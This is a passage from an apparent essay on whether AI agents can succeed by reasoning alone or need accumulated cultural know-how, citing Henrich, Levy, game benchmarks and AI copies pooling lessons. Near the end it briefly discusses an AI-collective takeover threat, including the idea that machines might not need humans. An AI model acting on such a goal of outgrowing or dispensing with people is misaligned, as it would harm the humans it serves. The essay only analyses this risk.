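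A reader of the essay objected that this depends on the task and the kind of learning available, and that more intelligent people also learn faster. The author replied that a bigger brain or network gets more out of the same data, but with diminishing returns, and asked which practical tasks need no trial and error. The author's example was predicting the motions of the planets, where one method works quite generally.

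Reasoning alone is most powerful where a few laws explain everything and weakest where the facts are numerous and unrelated, which is also where people depend most on local know-how. The same law governs a falling apple and the Moon's orbit, so a good enough theory of how apples fall also covers the Moon. But someone who learns that manioc contains cyanide still knows little about the dangers of nardoo. Even when facts are this unrelated, a better reasoner could think of more possible dangers and design tests that take less effort.

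### Hints, spare lives and books

Games are easier than the world in some ways. Designers usually make sure a player can win, and many leave hints, like the advice in NetHack's fortune cookies. A real place like Cooper's Creek was not designed so that newcomers could live there. When ARC Prize reported Astra's results, it said that its games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

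An agent can also die hundreds of millions of times in a simulated dungeon, whereas a robot or a patient can't. Simulation can replace some real failures, but only if its makers already understand the dangers well enough to include them. A simulated desert would teach an agent about nardoo only if someone had programmed in the plant's toxic enzyme. *Limits to Learning* cites the Moon landings, for which astronauts trained exhaustively in simulators but also needed experimental vehicles, and some of those tests ended in deaths.

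Language models are less comparable to lost explorers because they have already been trained on much of what people have written about surviving in unfamiliar places. A model sent to the Colombian Amazon today could explain why manioc needs so much preparation, as could an explorer who had read Henrich before setting out.

Levy considered this possibility in 2016, writing that AIs might gather much of human culture from digitised journals, newspapers and novels. But the plan assumes that know-how can be put into words without losing much, and he doubted that this is true of all practical skill. Some of what a Netsilik hunter knows may be skill of hand and eye, and much of the rest has never been written down.

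Written know-how also goes out of date. Henrich told Patel that in models of cultural evolution, learning from others works best when the environment changes at a moderate speed. If it hardly changes, genetic adaptation can be enough. If it changes very fast, the previous generation's lessons no longer apply, and individuals do better to learn for themselves. An AI in a quickly changing environment would get less from what it has read and would have to rely more on the kind of learning that *EdgeBench* measures.

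### Copies that compare notes

A capable AI would not have to explore alone. Hanania asked Henrich whether AIs might develop something like human culture, and Henrich said "the real worry" would come when people linked AIs up and they started learning from each other. As far as he knew, nobody was building them that way at the time. The Gemini agents that beat Minecraft in 2026 shared lessons with each other.

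Patel suggested to Henrich that AIs could pool what they learn much more extensively than people can. A person needs years to teach a child, but a company can copy everything an AI knows at once. If a thousand copies explored a thousand valleys, each could send back what it had found, and all the others could learn from one copy's fatal mistake. Henrich agreed that this could greatly expand what he calls the collective brain, the pool of knowledge that a connected group builds.

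This possibility supports Henrich's theory of human success but weakens the conclusion drawn from games. The copies would still depend on accumulated know-how, but they could build it up themselves instead of learning it from people who had lived in the place for centuries. Levy sees nothing in principle to stop AIs from doing this. *Limits to Learning* goes further and presents a group of AIs with its own culture as the main danger, and any single machine as unlikely to be able to threaten humanity.

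Henrich worried that the copies might be too much alike. He told Patel that many human innovations began with a chance meeting or with someone copying a technique wrongly, and that wars, epidemics and bad weather keep forcing people to try new things. Perfect copies in a stable environment would have fewer such accidents. They might also keep using a method long after it had stopped working. He thought running many different versions could solve the problem.

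Levy is more hopeful. Groups reason better when their members disagree, so he thinks intelligent machines would have a reason to keep people around and thriving. He admits that machines might produce enough variety among themselves, which would make that reason weak.

Identical copies of an agent are likely to miss the same hidden hazards. Suppose a hundred copies of the same explorer reached Cooper's Creek, each with its own camp and each convinced that cooking makes a plant safe. They would all prepare the nardoo in the same way and grow weak. Comparing notes would not help them find the cause, because none of them would have eaten anything different.
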